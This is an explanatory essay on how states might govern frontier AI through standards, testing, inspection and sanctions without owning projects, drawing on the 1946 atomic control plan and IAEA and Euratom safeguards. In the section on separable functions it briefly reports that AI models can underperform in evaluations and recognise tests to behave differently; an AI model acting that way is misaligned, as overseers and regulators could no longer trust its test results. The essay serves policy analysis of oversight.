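# International AI coordination without ownership: standards, monitoring and enforcement

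## What international bodies can do without owning an AI project

States can coordinate on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) without owning it. They can agree rules for the companies and public bodies that build AI, check compliance, and penalise violations, while the builders keep their laboratories, staff and profits. The alternative is a joint project, which several states own and govern together, roughly as European governments share the physics laboratory CERN. Nuclear energy, chemicals, civil aviation and finance all have international rules that do not transfer ownership, and many proposals for AI borrow from them. How much AI proposals can borrow depends on which tasks an outsider can do, which in turn depends on how developers make AI.

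### Developers, training runs and compute

A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains the most capable AI models. Such a model is a network of simple processing units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. A training run is the long computation that sets the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

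Compute means both the computing work that goes into training or running AI, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the chips that do this work. Compute is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Few organisations can pay this much, and they are concentrated in a few countries. The United States produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024, and China produced 24.2%. So for now, only a small number of host states (countries whose law governs a developer or a data centre) matter.

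Lawmakers can also use compute to decide which developers a law covers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The threshold is a rough proxy for capability, because developers can now make a model more capable by using more compute when it answers questions, and a count of training operations doesn't include that compute.

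### Why states might want common rules

One reason to coordinate internationally is that AI can cause harm across borders. A model trained in one country can help someone in a second country attack a hospital's computers in a third. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may therefore fail even within the regulating state's borders. Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *What should be internationalised in AI governance?*, put cross-border effects first among four reasons for moving a task to the international level. The others are that firms relocate to escape strict rules, some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and national rules may not fit together. *Position* (2026), which calls for shared technical protocols, illustrates the last problem with a system that counts as low risk in one jurisdiction and high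 risk in another, so its developer pays for the same assessment twice.

The other reason is fear that restraint will only help rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development.

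In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three competing labs that divide their chips among paying customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. If the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule on the share of compute that goes to capability research, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe drops to 4.1%. If one lab adopts the slower pace by itself, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. The more useful result is that a common standard can bind every lab and still regulate the wrong thing.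 When Gan makes every lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety but leaves them free to race, the risk falls only to 53.6%.

Rivals sometimes hold back without any rule. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), equally capable firms both pause while their capabilities are not too far above a safety threshold, and race once they are further above it. This is encouraging for the early stages but less so for the later ones, because restraint fails when capabilities are furthest ahead of safety. Gan's survey of similar models adds that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, which is an argument for monitoring even where the parties have good reasons to hold back.

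Coordination has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists lost sovereignty, less room for regulatory experiments, and long negotiations among countries that want different things. Even if an outside body could do a given task, the benefits may not outweigh these drawbacks.

### Standards, checks and penalties

A standard is a written requirement or test method that several countries or companies agree to use, whether or not it is legally binding. Some standards are much more detailed than others. Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, a toolkit produced with Microsoft, arranges governance instruments in a stack, with multilateral declarations at the top, legislation in the middle and technical industry standards at the bottom. The lower layers matter most for checking compliance, because a test method and a pass mark give an inspector far more to check against than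 a declaration that AI should be safe.

Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about what a project does, through reports, instruments, tests or inspectors. Verification is the use of that evidence to judge whether a party is keeping a particular commitment. A document from the United Nations splits the process into three phases: monitoring, technical analysis of what the monitors collected, and a judgement on compliance. Suppose a meter at a data centre records a month of unusually high power use. Reading the meter is monitoring. Concluding that the owner carried out an undeclared training run is verification, and the owner may dispute it. The same document warns that such judgements are political as well as technical. States put up with the intrusion because, as UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* explains, good verification can raise their confidence that giving up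 a military capability will improve their security instead of damaging it. (UNIDIR is the UN's disarmament research institute.)

Enforcement means imposing consequences for a breach, such as fines, withheld supplies or an order to stop. One kind of consequence, a market-access sanction, bars a country or company from selling, flying, banking or trading in other countries.

People often confuse ownership, operational control and halt power. Ownership is legal title to a project or its assets, usually with votes and a claim on the returns. Operational control is the power to decide from day to day what the project builds, trains and releases. A pension fund with shares in an AI company is a part owner without operational control, while a contractor may run a laboratory that the government owns. Halt power is the right or the technical ability to stop a training run or a deployed model. It is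 narrower than the other two because its holder may have no say in what happens before or after the stop.

### The functions and institutions under discussion

Much of the current debate starts from two publications of 2023. Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, listed eight functions that international bodies might perform. Four concern research and its spread:

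- conducting or supporting safety research
- building consensus on opportunities and risks
- developing frontier AI
- distributing access to it

The other four concern rules:

- setting safety norms and standards
- helping countries implement them
- monitoring compliance
- controlling inputs such as chips, data and models

The paper labels this second group "International Rulemaking and Enforcement", but the group has no entry for penalties. Ho and colleagues discuss them in a passage on how to persuade states to join, where they suggest restricting imports of AI from uncertified countries and giving only participants access to technology or compute.

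Ho and colleagues then grouped the functions into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access, and an AI Safety Project would do technical research. They had doubts about all four. For example, setting standards is slow compared with the pace of AI development, and a safety project might draw researchers away from the companies where their work matters most.

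Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models:

1. Scientific consensus-building, like the UN's climate panel, which assesses evidence without prescribing policy. Critics doubt that AI research is mature enough to support such a panel.
2. Political consensus-building and norm-setting, in forums such as the G7 or the OECD. Broad forums risk agreeing only on the lowest common denominator.
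3. Coordination of policy and regulation, as in civil aviation, where an international body aligns national rules and may also certify industries or countries.
4. Enforcement of standards or restrictions, through inspections, licences, export controls or bans. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, belong here, and this model has attracted an especially large number of proposals.
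5. Stabilisation and emergency response, such as early warning of accidents.
6. International joint research, on the pattern of CERN. In some versions the joint laboratory would also have a monopoly.
7. Distribution of benefits and access, like the vaccine alliance Gavi or the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel.

Only joint research clearly requires an international body to do its own AI work, and even then the body could limit itself to safety research on models that companies lend it. The strongest version of joint research is Miotti's proposed "Multilateral AGI Consortium", which would run the world's only advanced AI facility while a moratorium kept everyone else below a compute limit. An institution that distributes access to AI could either buy that access from existing developers or build the systems itself.

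Maas and Villalobos complained that most of the proposals they read were vague about what the institution would need to work. They also pointed out that creating new institutions is only one approach; others are extending existing bodies to cover AI and relying on national laws that have effects abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected a patchwork of institutions with different members, some including companies, and a mix of binding and voluntary commitments. A more recent proposal, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is consistent with that expectation. It calls for measures that would not require a share in any AI project: shared risk categories modelled on the international scale for nuclear incidents, a network for tracing AI-generated content, and common procedures for cross-border investigations.

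### Which functions separate from control

The table shows which of ten functions an outside body can perform with only information, access and a right to penalise, while the owner still decides what to build.

| Group | Function | What the outside body needs | What the owner still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | Setting standards | Technical expertise and agreement among the parties | What to build, and how to meet the standard |
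| Separable | Collecting incident reports | A duty to report and someone to receive the reports | How to run and repair the system |
| Separable | Testing models | Access to the model, at a depth that suits the test | What to train, and how to fix a failure |
| Separable | Inspecting sites and records | Right of entry, with protection for secrets | All ordinary operations |
| Separable | Imposing sanctions | Legal authority, or members who control a market or a supply | Whether to comply or bear the cost |
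| Borderline | Halt power | An order that binds, or a technical means of stopping | Everything, until someone uses the power |
| Borderline | Shared custody of model weights | A part of the key, or a veto over copying and use | What to train, but no longer every use of the result |
| Not separable | Choosing research aims | Operational control | Nothing on this point |
| Not separable | Allocating compute | Operational control | Nothing on this point |
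| Not separable | Dividing profits | Ownership, or a contract that gives equivalent rights | Nothing on this point |

A function that passes the test does not require ownership, but it may still not work well. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how the model did in internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders often see little of this. It also reports that models can underperform in evaluations, and that they increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. How much access outsiders get therefore matters. Ho and colleagues observed that outsiders can attack a model to find its weaknesses through an ordinary online connection, but to study its internal workings they need the weights, which a visitor might copy. One response is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access inside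 the company. Another is managed access, inspection rules that let a site hide trade or military secrets while still showing that it complies. There is precedent for scepticism, since the Americans who proposed international ownership of atomic energy in 1946 thought that inspection without ownership would fail.

Whether the power to halt a training run amounts to operational control depends on when an outside body may use it. If the body may stop a run only after the developer breaks a written rule, the halt is a penalty. If it may stop any run it considers unwise, the developer has to guess what it will tolerate and will probably start clearing plans with it in advance, which gives the body a good part of operational control. The proposals in Maas and Villalobos's review differ on this point. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's "global watchdog agency" would intercept and halt unlawful attempts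 to build general AI. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an agency whose approval developers would need before every deployment and before every training run above a certain size. That agency could refuse even a developer that had broken no rule.

Shared custody of weights raises a similar difficulty. If a developer encrypts its model and gives an international body one of the two keys needed to open it, neither can use the model alone. The body therefore gains no AI of its own, but a dispute over the key could shut down a commercial service. Requiring the second key only for moving the weights to a new site would not disrupt the developer's daily business.

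An outside body cannot allocate a developer's compute without running the developer, but it can set a ceiling. Gan's common rule limits the share of compute that goes to capability research, and each lab still chooses its experiments within that limit. Similarly, a government can tax profits, or a treaty can oblige a leading country to share some of its gains, without giving anyone else a vote on the rest. Such limits are standards unless they are so tight and detailed that they leave only one course of action.

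### Two routes from an international rule to a developer

An international body has no automatic authority over a company. Its rules can apply to a company if a treaty binds the host state and that state binds the company through domestic law. A company can also accept the rules directly, by contract, by certification or as a condition of market access. Tarn, an invented example, has its offices and data centre in one country and customers in thirty others. It is about to train a model well above the 10^26 threshold.

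On the treaty route, Tarn's host state joins an agreement that requires notice of large training runs, tests before release and inspection of data centres. Parliament passes a statute and appoints a regulator. Tarn files its notice with that regulator, whose staff test the model and visit the data centre under managed access. The international body mostly checks the regulator, though the treaty may let the body's own inspectors join some visits. If power records show that Tarn is training for longer than it declared, the regulator can fine the company or order it to stop, and can use the courts and police to enforce its decision.

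The weak point is that the host state may not be willing to act. If Tarn is a national champion, the government may prefer to ignore violations, and the international body can then act only against the government, by publishing a finding or asking other members to respond. According to Maas and Villalobos, Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions and that members raise trade barriers against those that fail. Domestic regulators would inspect closely, which keeps industrial secrets within the country. A treaty may be hard to get, however. Maas and Villalobos noted in 2023 that US policy was shifting from treaties towards nonbinding agreements.

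On the direct route, Tarn's government may not have signed any agreement. A group of large importing countries allows only certified models into their markets. Tarn wants to sell there, so it signs a contract with an approved certifier, accepts an embedded evaluator and promises to report incidents. When the evaluator discovers the undeclared training, the certifier withdraws the certificate and the importing countries close their markets to Tarn. A cloud company could impose similar terms in return for chips. This route can take effect much faster than a treaty, and it works even if Tarn's government is indifferent.

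However, the certificate requirement only influences Tarn to the extent that Tarn needs the market. Tarn might decide that thirty countries are not worth the trouble, or its government might forbid it to show foreigners anything. The requirement also doesn't reach a model that Tarn keeps for its own research, because that model never enters the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that leading companies hold internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, so the requirement misses some of the models that matter most.

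Direct acceptance with no consequence for violations is weaker still. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If Tarn had signed a text like that, the undeclared training might have caused it little more than embarrassment.

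Both routes depend on Tarn being a company. If the host state ran the project itself, the regulator and the developer would answer to the same ministers, and a domestic fine would only move money from one public account to another. A military project would also have no export sales to lose. That would leave pressure between states, and Ho and colleagues expected states to be especially wary here, because they would fear that others would cheat undetected or that inspectors would take secrets home. They saw some hope in the amount of compute that advanced AI needs, which makes a large project harder to hide.

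## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

The argument that inspection fails without ownership comes from a group of Americans who had first tried to design an inspection system. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly of them. Two months later the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states to propose controls. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the telephone executive Chester Barnard and two executives from chemical and electrical companies. After seven weeks they produced *A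 Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It recommended that an international body own and run every part of the industry that could lead to a bomb.

The consultants called inspection a vital part of any system. But they unanimously concluded that a ban on atomic weapons with inspectors as the only safeguard offered no prospect of security while governments ran their own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors.

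### Why inspectors would not be enough

Civil and military nuclear programmes share most of their materials and plants. Both start with uranium ore, and a reactor that produces heat for power can also produce plutonium, which can fuel another reactor or a bomb. If a treaty allows nuclear power but forbids bombs, an inspector who finds a reactor learns very little, because a breach depends on how the owner intends to use the plutonium, and the inspector has only the owner's word for that.

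Inspectors would therefore have to follow the material through every stage from the mine onwards. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium that bombs need. The inspectors would have to check accounts and instruments and also keep track of people, including scientists and probably students. The consultants expected trouble from so many foreigners with special privileges asking questions in mines and factories. Trade secrets would be at risk, and every visit would imply that the host government might be lying. They thought Americans would find the inspections as obnoxious as anyone else would.

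Inspectors would also know less than the people they inspected. An operator who found a smaller or cheaper way to enrich uranium would have no reason to tell them, and they would not know to look for that kind of plant. The enrichment plants of 1946 were easy to spot because they were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but the consultants warned that later plants might not be. Recruitment would make the problem worse, because good scientists would not want a career of auditing other people's work. The consultants feared that the job would attract the sort of men who had joined the prohibition squads. An agency that built reactors and did its own research could hire better people, who would then know what to look for.

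The consultants were most concerned about rivalry between governments. As long as governments could legally run these plants, each would want a reserve of uranium and industrial capacity in case the treaty collapsed. Each would also suspect its neighbours of wanting the same, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. Better instruments would not remove this rivalry.

International ownership was meant to solve all of these problems together. If only an international agency may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a breach, and an inspector who finds one needs no evidence about its purpose. The consultants called this a "red light". They accepted that a government might hide a single site, but thought a whole programme, from mine to bomb, would be too big to conceal.

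### What the Authority would own

The proposed Atomic Development Authority would own only the dangerous parts of the industry. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to obtain the raw material, make bomb-grade material from it, or turn that material into a weapon. States and companies could do the rest, mostly under licence.

| Activity | Class | Who would run it, and how |
|---|---|---|
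| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | The Authority, which would own or lease the deposits |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | The Authority, in its own plants |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Dangerous | The Authority, which would dispose of the by-product power |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The Authority alone |
| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Safe | States and private bodies |
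| Small research reactors | Safe | States and private bodies, with leased fuel and light inspection |
| Power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe, but marginal | States and private bodies, with leased fuel, design review and frequent visits |

Denatured fuel contains an added substance that makes it unsuitable for bombs until someone removes it. The consultants estimated that a government that diverted the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons. Even so, they expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants.

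According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), denaturing raised so many questions that within weeks General Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, called together its leading scientists to examine how much safety denaturing provided. If it failed, power reactors would be classed as dangerous and national industry would lose most of its share. The consultants had expected the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to shift, and they wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

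The consultants admitted that ownership also had a limit, because the Authority's guards could not stop a host country's army from seizing the plants on its territory. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one government seized its plants, other countries would have similar plants on their own soil. International ownership would give other countries warning of a seizure, but the response would still depend on national power.

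### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a revised plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, which was looser than the consultants' wording. The Authority had to manage the plants that made bomb material and own what they produced, but it did not necessarily need to own the buildings.

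Baruch's larger change was to have the treaty fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. The consultants had deliberately avoided both enforcement and the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such penalties. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system, including the penalties, was working.

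Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later with the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which covered weapons based on atomic energy and did not provide for an international owner. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported that states would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six, and that the veto would remain.

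Only the United States had bombs, and the Soviet draft would have required it to destroy them before anyone could check whether other countries were building their own. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists early, because control of raw materials came first, while the Americans kept their bombs until a later stage. The United States would also have taken an early risk, since Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. But the consultants assured their government that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition. The State Department published that assurance, so Soviet officials could read it too.

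In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947), Gromyko argued for banning atomic weapons before a full control system was designed. He said that designing the system would take a long time even if the work went well, and that meanwhile the United States was still making bombs and using them to pressure other countries. He also argued that states could ban atomic weapons because they had already banned gas and germ warfare. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, had drawn the opposite lesson from history in July 1946, when he listed earlier weapons bans that had failed, according to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal* (Papers Past). Baruch was willing to outlaw the bomb, but only within a wider treaty. In his December proposals, he held that a ban alone could not ensure that states used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, according to a Soviet telegram summarising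 them, published by the Wilson Center (1946).

The technical discussions were less contentious. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that in September, scientists from all twelve countries found no basis in the available facts for thinking effective control technically impossible. The Soviet scientist voted for this finding, with the reservation that the evidence was limited and most of the conclusions were hypothetical.

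The Soviet position on inspection shifted during 1946. In July Gromyko said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October a scientific adviser to his delegation warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. By February 1947 Gromyko accepted that these bodies could take some decisions by majority vote, as long as sanctions remained subject to the veto. But in March he was still refusing inspectors unlimited access, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*.

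On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based on the American proposals. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), lists Gromyko's main objections that day: the report did not place control within the Security Council system, its veto proposals amounted to rewriting the Charter, and a ban on atomic weapons should come first. The commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the plan went no further. In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

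### Ownership, sanctions or mistrust

None of the objections in the Australian cable concerned ownership. In a February 1947 speech, Gromyko did raise the Authority's right to own and manage plants, but he complained that the Authority would have no real means of using its powers, and he spent much more of the speech on the veto and the delayed ban. These objections do not show that Moscow would have accepted foreign managers in its uranium mines, since it would not accept inspectors with unlimited access. That refusal would also have prevented a thorough inspection scheme, so the plan's failure is poor evidence about whether ownership or inspection is easier to negotiate.

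Some contemporaries blamed the sanctions. A *New York Herald Tribune* report from the day after the vote, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. This leaves out the dispute over the order of steps, which mattered at least as much to Gromyko. Still, Baruch's insistence on abolishing the veto probably did the plan serious harm and gained very little. Punishing a great power would have risked war whatever the voting rules were, and the consultants had already assumed that other countries, once warned of a violation, would respond alone or together, which they could do even if the veto remained.

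In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway draws on Stalin's papers and traces the plan's failure to Stalin's aims. He points out that Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb and wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Criticising Baruch while offering a reasonable-sounding alternative served that purpose, whether or not an agreement was possible. Holloway also quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

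*The Manhattan Project* emphasizes the unequal starting positions more, and says it is unsurprising that a country without the bomb kept its veto. A third account stresses sovereignty. According to a US government chronology held by ICAAD, the powers still negotiating reported in October 1949 that the majority put world security first, while the Soviet Union put its own sovereignty first. This was the majority's description of itself, and it flatters the United States, which had kept its bombs throughout the talks.

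These explanations overlap but have different implications for what might have worked. An earlier American concession could have helped if unequal positions were the obstacle, but no draft would have succeeded if Stalin was going to build a bomb in any case. The archival evidence favours the second view, although Gromyko's recollection came very late and the cables do not show how Stalin would have answered a better offer. On either view, mistrust explains more of the plan's failure than the ownership clause does.

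### How far the argument reaches

Ownership looked practical to the consultants because of several premises specific to atomic energy. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, and it had few other commercial uses, so an agency could plausibly take control of the world's supply. The plants were huge, and denaturing seemed to offer a usable line between safe and dangerous work. Inspection looked hopeless for much more general reasons. Civil and military work overlap in many technologies, operators usually know more than inspectors, and rivals suspect each other.

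The case against relying on inspection alone therefore applies to AI more easily than the remedy of international ownership does. AI's nearest equivalent to uranium is the specialised chip, but factories can make more chips, and ordinary businesses want them. The plan also spread plants among countries, so a government that seized a reactor would have gained only that one. This has no good equivalent in AI, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model. Current plans for joint ownership of AI have the same problem.

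The argument also has a gap, because the warning comes from the ban on national plants and would be just as clear if nobody owned any plants at all. If a treaty forbade all enrichment, every enrichment plant would be a breach. The consultants needed an international owner because they wanted the benefits of atomic energy as well as the ban. For an activity that states are willing to give up entirely, a ban gives the same clear warning without a joint project.

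The consultants' rules for power reactors were a compromise between full international ownership and policing. National operators would run the reactors, while the Authority would approve the designs, lease out the fuel and send engineers to advise as well as inspect. The consultants trusted this arrangement only for plants they considered safe. Under the inspection system that states later adopted, inspectors also entered nationally run plants of the kind the consultants had called dangerous.

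## Nuclear safeguards: inspecting plants that states and companies own

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states founded in 1957, is based in Vienna and checks reactors, enrichment plants and fuel that governments and companies own. These checks, called safeguards, aim to detect whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons, early enough for other states to respond. At first they covered single plants or shipments. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

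### From the treaty to the plant operator

The Agency deals with governments, so its requirements reach a plant's owner through national law. The NPT obliges the state to sign a safeguards agreement, which requires it to run a national accounting system for nuclear material. The state then passes a law that makes proper accounts a condition of the owner's licence. At Rokkasho in northern Japan, for example, a private company, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, owns a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The company measures the material and keeps the accounts. Japanese regulators collect its reports, and the government sends them to the Agency. If the figures do not add up, the company is accountable to the regulators, and Japan to the Agency.

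The state first declares its nuclear material to the Agency and provides the design of each plant, which inspectors compare with the actual building. The state and the Agency then agree a confidential document for each plant, called a facility attachment. It divides the plant into accounting areas, fixes the points where the operator measures material going in and out, and sets how often inspectors will come. About once a year the operator takes stock of all the nuclear material in the plant. Inspectors check the result by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation, and sending small samples to the Agency's laboratories.

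Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. An inspector who has measured a container of plutonium closes it with a numbered seal, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, nobody needs to measure the contents again. Cameras record whether anyone has moved fuel in a storage pond. Inspectors call the unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and if they lose it, they have to determine again what is there. In 2025 the Agency verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The Agency also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

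Trade secrets were an early difficulty, especially at plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges. The design of a centrifuge is commercially valuable and useful to a bomb programme. In the early 1980s, six countries with centrifuge projects worked out a compromise with the inspectors. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at about two hours' notice, a limited number of times a year. They see enough to tell whether the operator has rearranged the pipework to make bomb-grade uranium, without learning how the machines work. Companies have tolerated these inspections for four decades, although the 1946 consultants had expected this kind of intrusion to be unacceptable.

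The Agency draws conclusions about states at the end of each year. For 2024 it did so for 175 of 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 had little or no declared nuclear material and were still using an outdated agreement that exempts such states from most checks. The conclusions also vary in strength. According to a breakdown published by Energy Jobline (2025), the Agency concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use in 61 states, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. It reached the same limited conclusion for another 31, which had not accepted the extra agreement that gives inspectors the means to look for undeclared material. Excluding eight states with more limited kinds of agreement, that leaves 75 for which the Agency concluded that all nuclear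 material was in peaceful use.

### How much can go missing

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the Agency sets goals for how large a loss they should detect and how quickly. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For material that can go more or less directly into a weapon, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel* gives this quantity as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. Uranium-235 is the variety that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. Timeliness goals depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

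| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These goals are realistic at a power reactor, because the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. At a reprocessing plant, the plutonium is dissolved in acid and flows through pipes and tanks, so inspectors have to measure it instead, and every measurement has an error. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explained the consequences in a 1990 paper, which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* calls seminal.

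Accountants of nuclear material calculate a figure called material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no theft, the result would be zero. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Rokkasho's designers planned for, and the standard deviation of the result is 1% of that, or 80 kg. Then even with no theft, the result will differ from zero by more than 80 kg in about one year in three.

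Inspectors therefore need an alarm level. If they will tolerate a false alarm in 5% of years, they must set it at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A theft must exceed that level by another 1.645 standard deviations to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm, for a total of 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Someone who took 8 kg, one significant quantity, would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. To catch that theft equally reliably, the plant would have to reduce its yearly error to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of what passes through.

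Closing the books every month reduces the smallest loss that inspectors would reliably detect to about 22 kg, because only about 667 kg of plutonium passes through in a month and a 1% error is 6.7 kg. But 22 kg is still nearly three significant quantities, and it excludes the uncertainty about how much plutonium is in the pipes, which the operator cannot empty every month. A thief could also take the plutonium slowly, one kilogram at a time. Adding up the monthly figures does not solve this if an instrument is biased, because a gauge that reads 1% low in January will probably still read 1% low in December.

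At large reprocessing plants, inspectors stay on site, use their own instruments and watch the routes by which plutonium could leave. These measures make theft much harder, but they do not establish how much plutonium is in the plant. If a camera fails for a week, inspectors cannot use the plant's accounts to confirm that no plutonium was taken during that time.

### Euratom's title to nuclear material

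Europe has a second inspection system, under which an international body owns the nuclear material. Six states founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957, and its members today are the members of the European Union. Article 86 of its treaty makes plutonium and enriched uranium the property of the Community, apart from material for defence. Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption". A French or German utility pays for its fuel, decides when to burn it and takes the profit or loss. The Community has held legal title for almost seventy years without coming to run the power stations.

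The Community's legal title to some nuclear material also seems to add little to inspections. The European Commission's inspectors get their powers from a separate chapter of the treaty, which applies equally to natural uranium, even though the Community does not own it. The same chapter sets out penalties that fall directly on companies. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, take away the nuclear material, or put the company under outside administrators for up to four months. In 1990 it appointed administrators at Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a fuel manufacturer in Lingen, Germany. This penalty gave outsiders some operational control for a short time, and the Commission did not need shares in the company to impose it.

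Euratom can do this because its members accept a common court and common laws that bind companies without a national statute. The IAEA has no comparable court or laws, and when a government itself breaks the rules, the Agency depends on other governments to respond.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT at the start, and Agency inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s and found the declared material in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and they uncovered a large programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Part of it had been at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no right to enter before the war.

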